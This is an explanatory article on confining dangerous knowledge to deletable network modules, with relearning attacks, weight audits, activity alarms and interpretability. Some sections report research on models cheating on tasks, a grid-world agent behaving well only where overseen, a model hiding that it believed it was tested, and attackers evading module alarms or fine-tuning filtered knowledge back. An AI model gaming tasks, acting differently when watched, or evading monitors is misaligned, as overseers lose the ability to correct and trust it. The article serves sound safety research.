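The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so recovering the SGTM model took about two thirds as much biology text as training it. The RMU model needed only about a tenth as much, so most of its knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

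Slow relearning is evidence that the knowledge is absent, because knowledge left in the weights would normally speed up fine-tuning. It isn't proof, since a different learning rate or selection of texts might bring the knowledge back sooner. An average loss can also mask a few hundred dangerous facts that return within the first steps while thousands of others have to be learned again.

The rate of recovery alone can't show whether fine-tuning recovers old facts or teaches new ones. A more sensitive test would fine-tune the model on some virology facts and then ask about others that can't be inferred from them. If the model recovers those too, they must already have been in its weights.

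### Damage that looks like removal

A damaged model may also relearn slowly, because it has to recover its general abilities along with the biology. The SGTM model did have a higher loss on general text than the filtered models, so as a control, Shilov and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning from earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, whose loss on general text was about the same as the finished SGTM model's. These checkpoints came after 8,500 of 9,689 training steps for weak filtering and after 8,000 for strict filtering.

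SGTM now recovered in about as many steps as weak filtering, and stayed ahead of strict filtering only for roughly the first 100 steps. Its biology loss also fell faster at first than the weakly filtered model's, before the two curves merged. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that SGTM had removed some biology only superficially. In this fairer comparison, SGTM therefore performs on par with removing the biology articles. The result does not support the stronger reading of the table, that SGTM matches strict filtering.

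Even so, matching weak filtering is a good result for a model trained on every biology article. The control also helps explain why SGTM's biology loss after deletion was higher than even the strictly filtered model's. Part of the difference could be real, if the module had absorbed biology from unlabelled articles, but part of it was evidently shallow. The loss curves looked similar when Shilov and colleagues repeated the removal, targeting articles on military history and warfare.

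When every forest story had a label, filtering was the most robust to retraining in Cloud and colleagues' experiment. Expand, Route, Ablate, the older method, ended with a higher loss on forest stories than RMU after retraining, but it was no better than RMU once Cloud and colleagues made the same correction for general damage. Applying it and RMU to the same model worked better than either alone.

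Relearning was about as slow for GRAM and NULLs as for filtered models, though the attack on GRAM used far less text than the Wikipedia test.

### How durable is filtering itself?

Each of these tests uses a filtered model as the standard, so at best it can show that a module is as good as filtering. *Deep Ignorance* made this standard look high, because its filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on dual-use biology. But a long attack on a small model can be cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run on the 6.9-billion-parameter model would cost about 50 dollars if the attacker already has a suitable data set.

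Maiwald and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested how durable data filtering is in models that learn from proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn to fill in hidden amino acids much as a language model predicts words. The group trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

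Filtering worked at first. It made the models' predictions worse for viral proteins and left those for other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size, and at 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124.

Then they fine-tuned the filtered models on the withheld viral proteins until the models matched unfiltered ones of the same size. The two smallest models caught up before the first measurement. The largest took between 12 and 20 hours on a single H100, a common AI chip, which cost 47 to 79 dollars and used roughly 0.25 to 0.4 percent as much compute as its original training. The fine-tuning slightly worsened predictions for non-viral proteins, but it improved predictions for viral proteins by much more.

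The largest filtered model recovered some of the lost ability to predict viral mutations without any viral data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which closed 63 percent of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained behind.

The attacker was assumed to have the entire withheld data set, which is realistic for proteins because most sequences are public, but may be less so for other kinds of knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model per setting and used one architecture, and their measures don't show whether a model could help someone cause harm. The computation needed for recovery also rose steeply with model size, from at most 4.6 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of calculations) at 650 million parameters to at least 14 at 3 billion.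 Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing model weights. The protein results weaken that justification, and do so equally for a model published without its virology module. If a relearning test finds no difference between that model and one trained on filtered data, then training left little of the capability in the shared weights. The test does not show how long an attacker would need to restore the capability, which depends on the attacker's data and budget.

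### Information in the prompt

An attacker may not need to change the weights, because a user can paste a virology paper into the prompt unless the company hosting the model screens for it. Maiwald and colleagues raise a similar concern about protein models that look up related sequences while running.

With the module off, a model may still answer correctly by using information in the prompt. A test can mistake this for leakage, even though the knowledge comes from outside the model. A question that includes a helpful passage tests both reading and knowledge, so the filtered reference model should get the same passage. If a short hint is enough for the module-off model but not for the reference model, the rest of the knowledge probably came from the shared weights.

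## What can be read from a module's weights and activity?

The tests described so far score what a model predicts or writes. When a capability's location is known, people can also examine the module itself. The easiest check is whether the model users interact with contains the module. It is harder to tell whether the module is in use at a given moment, and much harder to work out what its neurons compute.

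### Is the module in the served model?

A weights file stores the network's parameters in arrays called tensors and records each tensor's shape. Deleting the virology module from Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter GRAM model removes 640 of the 8,960 neurons in each feed-forward layer, which makes the file about 98 megabytes smaller at two bytes per parameter. An auditor with the file can check the shapes in seconds without running the model. If the developer set the module's weights to zero instead of deleting them, the auditor can check for the zeros.

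The shapes show how many neurons remain but not which ones. A dishonest developer could keep the virology neurons, delete 640 others per layer and reorder the rest, since a layer sums its neurons' contributions and their order doesn't affect the result. To rule this out, the auditor also needs the full file. The shared weights in the two files should match exactly, and switching off the extra neurons in the full file should make the model worse at virology. This comparison works for GRAM but not for Expand, Route, Ablate, which fine-tunes the remaining weights after the deletion.

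If a developer merges a LoRA adapter into the matrix it modifies, the matrix keeps its original shape, so a shape check can't detect the adapter. The auditor would have to compare the matrix's values with those of the base model. A shape check would also miss El Feghali and colleagues' design, in which a secret swap of weights unlocks the hidden abilities, because the shapes are the same before and after the swap.

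Once an auditor has approved a model file, they can identify it by its cryptographic hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the auditor publishes the hash, anyone who downloads the model can confirm that it is the approved one. Rounding the weights to a coarser format also changes the hash, so the auditor should hash the version that will be deployed.

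GRAM and NULLs can both turn a capability off in software, without changing the weights. The auditor therefore has to check the program and its settings as well as a hash of the weights.

When a company hosts the model, outsiders never receive the file. Hardware attestation can partly replace it. Some processors contain a secret key from the manufacturer, and a check with such a processor could work like this:

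1. The machine computes hashes of the program and the weights file as it loads them.
2. The auditor sends a random number, which prevents the machine from reusing an old reply.
3. The processor signs the hashes and the random number with its key.
4. The auditor verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved files.

This shows that one machine loaded the approved files, but the company could send customers' questions to another machine. To prevent that, the program can generate an encryption key and include it in the signed reply. The customer's software then encrypts each question so that only this program can read it.

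| What the auditor has | What the auditor can verify | What the auditor must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The reduced file | The number of neurons, or that certain weights are zero | That the missing neurons were the module |
| The reduced file and the full file | Which neurons are missing, and that the others are unchanged | That the company serves the reduced file |
| Both files and a signed attestation | That a particular machine loaded the approved program and weights | The chip's manufacturer, the chip's physical security, and the absence of flaws in the program |
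| Only the model's answers | That these answers match those of an approved copy, if the auditor has one | That other users get the same model |

### Module activity as an alarm

If the module stays in the model, its activity might show when someone is using the capability. In an appendix, Cloud and colleagues suggest monitoring modules with known functions for this purpose. They did not test the idea, and no one seems to have published a test of it on a built-in module.

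An alarm could measure the size of the module's contribution to each layer's output, relative to that of the shared neurons. This number would rarely be zero, because a GRAM module that is on processes every token, and its neurons have learned to respond to ordinary sentences from the general text in its training. A large contribution might also have little effect on later layers. Running the model twice, with the module on and off, and comparing the predictions would measure the module's actual effect, but would take twice the computation.

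The developer would then measure activity in a large sample of ordinary conversations and choose a threshold that few of them exceed. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and 100 of them draw on advanced virology. If 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations and 90 percent of virology ones exceed the threshold, the service gets 90 correct alarms a day and about 1,000 false ones. A higher threshold might reduce these rates to 0.01 and 70 percent, which gives 70 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. The lower threshold may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a request for the user's credentials, but not if it ends the conversation.

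A false alarm could mean that the module has learned something besides virology, such as the style of scientific papers. An alarm can also be correct but unhelpful. The module might respond strongly while the model proofreads a newspaper article about flu vaccines, because reading about viruses and giving advice about them may activate the same neurons.

Misses are more serious, and they are most likely where confinement has failed, because the shared weights can then produce an answer without the module. An attacker could also search for prompts that get an answer while keeping the module's activity low. The developer can switch the module off for users without permission, which leaves no activity to detect. An alarm would be more useful for a vetted laboratory that needs the module on, because the alarm could record which sessions relied on it.

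In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons as detectors in ordinary models, which have no modules. They chose the neurons by looking at which passages activated them most and what they contributed to the output, without training on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or a search for similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer who has built a module already has labelled text and could use it to train a classifier on the module's activity. That might work better than a simple threshold, but the alarm would then be a learned safeguard, with the usual uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs.

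### Do ordinary experts match human subjects?

Mixture-of-experts models already produce a record of activity with little extra computation, because the router chooses a few experts for every token. If one expert handled medicine, counting how often the router chose it would show which conversations were about medicine.

Evidence suggests that ordinary experts rarely divide the work this way. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) reports that when different models answered the same question, their choices of experts overlapped by about 60 percent, no more than for entirely different questions. The experts a model used for a prompt didn't predict the ones it used for the answer. In deeper layers, unrelated texts activated nearly identical experts, especially in reasoning models. The paper's explanation is that a router is a linear map, so it sends tokens to similar experts when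 the network represents them similarly. Understanding the router's choices would therefore require understanding those representations, a long-standing unsolved problem.

*RouterInterp* (2026) points out that text contains far more fine-grained categories, such as specific topics, grammatical constructions and patterns of reasoning, than a layer has experts. If 10,000 categories were spread over 64 experts, each expert would serve about 156. A person could name an expert's subject if its categories were all similar, but an expert can also specialise in unrelated categories, in which case knowing that the router chose it reveals little about the text.

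Developers can get a closer match by fixing the assignment before training. Wang and Lei (2026), in *SpecDrop*, gave each labelled category its own branch of the network. All the branches process every input, and the label determines how much each one counts. In their smallest image model, which has 20 categories, the assigned branch has a weight of 0.7 and each of the others 0.3. The program divides these by their total:

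0.7 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.4

The assigned branch therefore supplies about 11 percent of the mixture and each other branch about 5 percent. Other things being equal, a branch gets a learning signal about 2.3 times as strong from its own category as from any other.

After training, Wang and Lei switched off one branch at a time and measured how much performance dropped on each category. The table shows how often a category's performance dropped most when its own branch was switched off, averaged over three training runs. The control had the same architecture, but its branches always had equal weights.

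| Data | Model size | Categories | SpecDrop | Control | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 1.7 million parameters | 20 | 68.3% | 3.3% | 5% |
| ImageNet (images) | 22 million | 46 | 100% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| SlimPajama (text) | 30 million | 7 | 94.4% | 5.6% | 14.3% |
| SuperNI (instructions) | Adapters on a model with about 1.2 billion | 20 | 22.2% | 0% | 5% |

The branches matched the labels well in three of the four settings, but this didn't improve predictions on text. Perplexity on SlimPajama was 45.4, compared with 45.3 for the control. Wang and Lei blame the labels, which describe whole documents. By their measure, 56 percent of the 512-token passages mixed at least two topics. Virology papers could have the same problem because they also discuss statistics, chemistry and medicine.

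SpecDrop's branch weights can't serve as an alarm, because someone has to supply the category label with each input. The match between branches and labels also doesn't show that each category is confined to its own branch. In the 20-category model, the other 19 branches make up 89 percent of the mixture, so a category can depend most on its own branch and still rely heavily on the others.

### What do a module's neurons compute?

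A module's label describes the data the developer trained it on, not what it computes. In GRAM, the virology module's label leaves out most of this data, because the module also learned from several times as much general text as virology text. Its neurons may hold facts about viruses, technical vocabulary, conventions of scientific writing or something useful for any subject.

Knowing a module's location makes the search smaller. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model, the biology module has 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. Testing every pair of neurons within the module would take 2,016 tests per layer, compared with about 8.4 million for the whole layer. But the module's neurons respond to information that the shared weights write to the residual stream, so explaining them also means explaining part of the shared network.

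A neuron inside a module can serve several purposes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in an 8-billion-parameter model that helps produce the word "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. If such a neuron formed in a cybersecurity module, deleting the module might also weaken the model's knowledge of the Bible.

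Researchers disagree about how often individual neurons mix meanings. Many came to think that neurons mix too many meanings to study directly, and instead trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features. If those features don't line up with neurons, a module boundary drawn around neurons could cut through them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as these autoencoders do, and used this to trace computations through the neurons themselves.

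In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. Cammarata estimates that in a model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90 percent of these responses have one main job and another 7 percent or so have two related jobs. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the 90 percent figure depends on how many weak responses one counts and on what qualifies as one job.

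Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. For each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neurons in the chosen experts, and the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. From a description, another model could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, and telling a passage from random text is easier than telling a virology passage from one on bacteria.

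inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 models and allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, so explaining a single prediction takes far more work in a larger model.

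inneratom-ai also found a problem that any study of a module should avoid. Neurons inside experts looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent to them. In two models, sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering program instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent order came from the sorting. (inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested.) In the same way, the neurons in a virology module will look like virology neurons to anyone who examines them only on virology papers. Researchers should also record their activity on general text, with the module on.

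### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to train the network so that its parts are easier to explain. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains models with most of their weights forced to zero, which leaves each neuron with few connections. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could while it still did the task. What remained, called a circuit, was on average about 16 times smaller than the circuit from an ordinary model with a similar loss. Deleting only the circuit severely reduced performance on the task, so the rest of the network had no adequate substitute for it.

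*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories, and an ordinary 70-million-parameter model for comparison. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights had an explanation that passed the paper's checks, a far larger fraction than in the ordinary models. However, one weight can take part in several circuits and do something different in each.

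Sparse training makes a circuit easier to read but doesn't determine in advance where the network will store its knowledge of virology. A developer can choose that location with gradient routing, which doesn't itself make the contents readable. The developer could try to combine the two methods by forcing most of the module's weights to zero and leaving the shared weights dense. This would limit the drawbacks of sparsity to a small part of the network, but the module might then learn less, and the shared weights might learn what the module couldn't.

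### From complete explanations to nearer goals

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks completely by splitting them into understandable components and describing how these work together. In December 2026, the team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and more urgent uses for interpretability had appeared. For example, newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

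These decisions concern whole networks, and a module with a few dozen neurons per layer might be easier to explain. But the decisions are a reason not to base the case for modules on fully explaining their contents. Cloud and colleagues instead argued that developers might get significant safety guarantees by controlling a few critical mechanisms, such as those behind hazardous knowledge, without understanding the rest of the network.

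Some newer tools could still help to examine a module. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe a network's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this. A researcher could compare the descriptions of the residual stream with a virology module on and off. The descriptions would need independent confirmation, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions. According to Lindsey, tools that translate activity into text already support some of Anthropic's monitors, but they aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of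 defence.

Developers can also inspect the shared weights. Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons of models after post-hoc unlearning of cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. After deleting a virology module, a developer could look for virology neurons among the shared ones and compare any they find with the neurons of a filtered reference model.

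## Which capabilities can be confined?

How well a module works depends partly on what the developer tries to put in it. Knowing a footballer's birthplace hardly helps a model predict other text, so the rest of the network can do without it. Planning ahead helps with almost everything, so moving it into a module might leave the rest of the model useless. The table lists capabilities in order of how hard they should be to confine, starting with the easiest. The order is a judgement, because nobody has tried to confine them all in the same model.

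| Capability | Closest experiment | Largest model | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated facts | NULLs, single Wikipedia articles | 1 billion parameters | Probability of the right answer |
| A language | SGTM, Spanish | 64 million | Loss on text |
| A subject | GRAM, virology and others | 5 billion | Loss on text |
| A programming skill | GRAM, Lisp | 5 billion | Loss on code |
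| A learned behaviour | GRAFT, cheating on tasks | 32 billion | How often the model cheats |
| Planning or deception | None | – | – |

The evidence on programming is weaker than the table suggests. Roland and colleagues chose Lisp as a stand-in for a rare or private codebase, and measured only how well the model predicted Lisp code. Nobody has tested whether a model with its Lisp module off can write working Lisp programs. A model that has learned Python can already use concepts such as loops and sorting, so a page of Lisp syntax in the prompt might be enough for it to write them. The evidence on cybersecurity has a similar gap, because that module learned from research papers and not from breaking into computers.

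### Entangled capabilities

Two capabilities are entangled when they depend on some of the same knowledge. For example, a vaccine researcher needs to know how viruses enter cells and how the immune system recognises them, and much of that knowledge would also help someone make a weapon. If a developer puts all of it in the virology module, vaccine researchers without access to the module lose it. If the developer confines only what is specific to weapons, the general biology stays in the shared weights, and a capable model or user may be able to work out the rest from it.

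Cloud and colleagues use this example to argue against relying on data filtering, which they say would be either too narrow to prevent the harm or so broad that it made the model useless at biology. They think gradient routing could remove a more limited set of capabilities, but concede that removing one capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it. They claim only that routing might offer a better trade-off.

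The Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues shows some of this damage. A model trained without the biology articles was worse at predicting text on medicine, chemistry and environmental science than a model trained on everything. The SGTM model's loss on those subjects was higher still, though not as high as that of a model trained without those subjects as well as biology. The model trained without only the biology articles is better evidence of entanglement, because part of SGTM's extra loss may come from flaws in the method. Neither result settles the vaccine example, because nobody has tested whether a model with its virology module off can still help with vaccine work, or how much it could help with a weapon.

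### Stored and derivable knowledge

A capability is stored if the model has it because training taught it that particular thing, and derivable if the model can work it out from other knowledge. Ghosal and colleagues give the example of a newspaper investigation into a company's environmental violations. If only that article names the whistleblower, a model that loses the article should lose the name but still be able to explain environmental regulation, which it learned from many other sources.

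Some facts appear in only one source but can be worked out without it, like the inferred facts in the Wikipedia experiment with NULLs. A module can't confine such facts, because the model can produce them from its shared weights without having learned them there from the article.

Whether a fact can be derived also depends on the model. Ghosal and colleagues sorted their facts by whether one retrained billion-parameter model could predict them. A larger model, or one that reasons at length before answering, could presumably infer more of them. Skills may be easier to derive than arbitrary facts, because a model can work out a procedure from general principles but not a stranger's name. Consistent with this, Maiwald and colleagues found that training a filtered protein model on non-viral proteins restored some of its ability to predict mutations in viral ones.

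### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A much larger model shows how far a dangerous skill can develop without training material aimed at it. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. During development, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it hacking. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes successful attempts more likely. Moonshot removed both, and AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model kept its general coding skills.

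Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3 percent for the previous model, Kimi K3.

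The score therefore rose by 57.2 points without the cuts and by 47.7 points with them, so about five sixths of the improvement didn't depend on the removed material. The cuts may matter more than this suggests, because the test was nearly too easy for the uncut version. The cuts doubled the share of unsolved tasks, from 9.5 to 19 percent.

One explanation is that the skill can largely be derived from ordinary programming knowledge. A programmer has to understand how a program handles memory to fix it, and the same understanding helps to break it. But some security knowledge may also have remained despite the cuts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained (further trained) version of Kimi K3, so the cuts presumably came too late to affect what Kimi K3 had already learned. They may also have missed security material in ordinary code. The scores don't distinguish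 between these explanations.

They also can't show how well a module would have worked, because Moonshot didn't build one. A security module present from the start might have absorbed material that the filter missed, and deleting the module would then have lowered the score further. But if the model mostly derives its exploits from general programming, deleting a module would have done little more than the filter did. To find out, someone would have to build a security module into a model as capable as Kimi K3 and run the same test with the module off. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 560 times as many as the largest GRAM model.

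### An agent with one expert per goal

To remove a behaviour, a developer may need to remove only the tendency towards it and can leave the underlying ability in place. Cloud and colleagues tried this in their grid world, using a network of about 273,000 parameters. The grid has 25 squares, with a diamond and a ghost in random positions. The agent moves one square at a time, and an episode ends when it reaches either object or after 32 moves.

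The goal was to train an agent to go to the diamond and avoid the ghost. However, the training program could detect whether the agent had reached the diamond or the ghost only if that square was under oversight. At the start of each episode, the program randomly marked squares for oversight, with a probability called the oversight level. The agent could see the marks, so it could learn to behave well only on squares under oversight. Cloud and colleagues point out that no reward function can specify the desired behaviour under these conditions.

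The network has a diamond expert, a ghost expert and a gate, each of which receives the full state of the grid. The gate gives the experts weights that add up to 1, and the weighted mixture determines the probability of each move. Training taught the agent to reach both kinds of square. When the agent reached either kind under oversight, only the matching expert learned from the episode, and the program trained the gate to select that expert. After any other episode, the whole network learned as usual. After training, Cloud and colleagues steered the agent using only the diamond expert.

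Cloud and colleagues compared this with two other ways of using the same labels. Ordinary training gave a reward of −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching any other target. Filtering discarded every episode whose outcome the program couldn't see. They scored the agents on 512 new grids, counting a diamond as 1 and a ghost as −1. Each move reduced the value by 3 percent, so a diamond reached after ten moves was worth about 0.74.

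At 1 percent oversight, the diamond expert had some success and did better than both alternatives. At 5 percent, it performed about as well as they did at 30 percent. Much of the alternatives' improvement at higher oversight levels came from having more test grids with oversight.

Filtering failed no matter how long training lasted, and a shortage of episodes can't be the whole reason. Cloud and colleagues trained another agent on a similarly reduced number of episodes but gave the program access to every outcome, and that agent eventually learned the task. Filtering kept only episodes that ended on checked squares, which presumably taught the agent little about reaching unchecked ones.

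Steering by deletion works only if the remaining policy behaves coherently by itself, and Cloud and colleagues warn that it won't always do so. In the grid world, each expert receives the whole grid and can learn to walk without the other. In a more complicated agent, the deleted part might also contain something that every goal requires, such as the ability to recognise obstacles.

### Cheating in a removable adapter

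Ward and colleagues had the same difficulty with GRAFT, so for part of training they switched on only the adapter they meant to keep. Leaving out this step made no significant difference in the arithmetic puzzle. But in two of the six toy environments, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero without it, and in a third it fell below that of the untrained model.

GRAFT can also remove some useful skill, because honest attempts update both adapters and one is then deleted. If the full model starts cheating on every attempt, it produces no honest solutions for training to reward. Neither problem was serious on the arithmetic puzzle. On a version of the puzzle where cheating was impossible, the 8-billion-parameter model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles after the deletion than before training. Inoculation prompting, which asks the model to cheat during training and drops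 the request afterwards, reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

Ward and colleagues tested the removal of cheating from a 32-billion-parameter model. Half of the training records contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. They then gave each model 99 new tasks with an instruction to cheat. The GRAFT model never cheated, while the untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered records each cheated on roughly 30 percent of the tasks. A model with the same two adapters as the GRAFT model but no routing cheated on about 80 percent. Each method had only one training run, and most methods had similarly low rates of cheating without the instruction to cheat.

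The GRAFT model therefore cheated less than the model it started from. Since that original model was frozen inside it, the ability to cheat can't have disappeared. The remaining adapter must have made the model less likely to use that ability, and removing that adapter too would restore the original model and its 30 percent cheating rate. GRAFT removed what the deleted adapter contributed, but the lower cheating rate afterwards depends on a learned tendency, much as refusal does.

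It is also unclear why GRAFT works on unlabelled cheating. Absorption may explain it. Alternatively, the removable adapter may already make the full model likely to cheat, so an unlabelled example adds little new information and barely changes either adapter. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory experiments, they did not find the strong separation in gradient sizes that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

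### Planning and deception

Nobody has published an experiment that confines a general ability such as planning or deception to a module, although the hope of doing so helped motivate gradient routing. In a 2024 talk, Alex Turner, who co-wrote the gradient routing paper with Cloud and others, described a model trained to help with machine learning research that might also learn to predict human psychology. Turner wanted the model to help people without thinking so much about how to manipulate them.

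The first obstacle is finding target data. A model has to understand something of what people believe to follow a novel or teach a student, and it has to plan in order to write a program or a proof. A developer who labelled all the text that teaches these abilities would label a large part of the training data. The developer would also lack the usual standard of comparison, a model trained without any such text, because that model would hardly be useful.

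It is more realistic to route only particular kinds of deception into the module, ones that a monitor can recognise, as Ward and colleagues did with cheating. Deleting the module might then make the model less inclined to deceive in those situations, but the model would still be able to deceive.

### What later training does to the boundary

Instruction tuning, in which a network learns from example requests and replies, and reinforcement learning both normally update the whole model. The GRAM and NULLs papers leave open how this affects the boundary, and Roland and colleagues think this training could either reinforce or erode it.

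Suppose a developer tunes a GRAM model with its virology module on and lets every weight change. Any example reply about viruses then updates the shared weights directly. Reinforcement learning could transfer knowledge from the module to the shared weights even without new virology text. If the module enables the model to give a correct answer, training adjusts all the weights to make that answer more likely.

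Tuning with the module off would prevent this transfer, but the module would not adapt to the changes in the shared weights, so a vetted laboratory might get a worse model. The developer could instead label the tuning data and route it, as in the original training. GRAFT shows that routing can work during tuning, but it used new adapters on a frozen model, so it did not test whether routing preserves an existing boundary.

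Later training can also create capabilities that the module never contained. Kimi's exploit score rose from 33.3 to 81 percent after Moonshot had tried to remove security material from the later training. If Kimi K3 had contained a security module, general coding tasks could still have improved the hacking ability of the shared weights, because no label would have directed that learning to the module. A developer would therefore have to repeat the deletion and relearning tests on the finished assistant.

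### Continual learning

A commenter on the LessWrong post by Roland and colleagues asks whether GRAM would remain useful once models can learn continually and re-derive knowledge that the developer removed.

The commenter replies that the same objection applies to data filtering, but that both methods are still worthwhile because of monitoring and the effort needed to supply the missing text.

This reply is convincing for information in the prompt, which is the case the commenter discusses. It is weaker for a model that updates its weights as it works, because what one user teaches it could remain available to the next. A developer could try to confine those updates to the module as well, but this would require reliable labels for everything the model reads. If the model instead derives the missing knowledge from general biology, the prompt may contain nothing suspicious, and a monitor would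 have to catch the reasoning or the answer. Someone running a downloaded copy can leave out the monitor. Removing the module would then protect only by making the model derive the knowledge, which would take less work for a more capable model.
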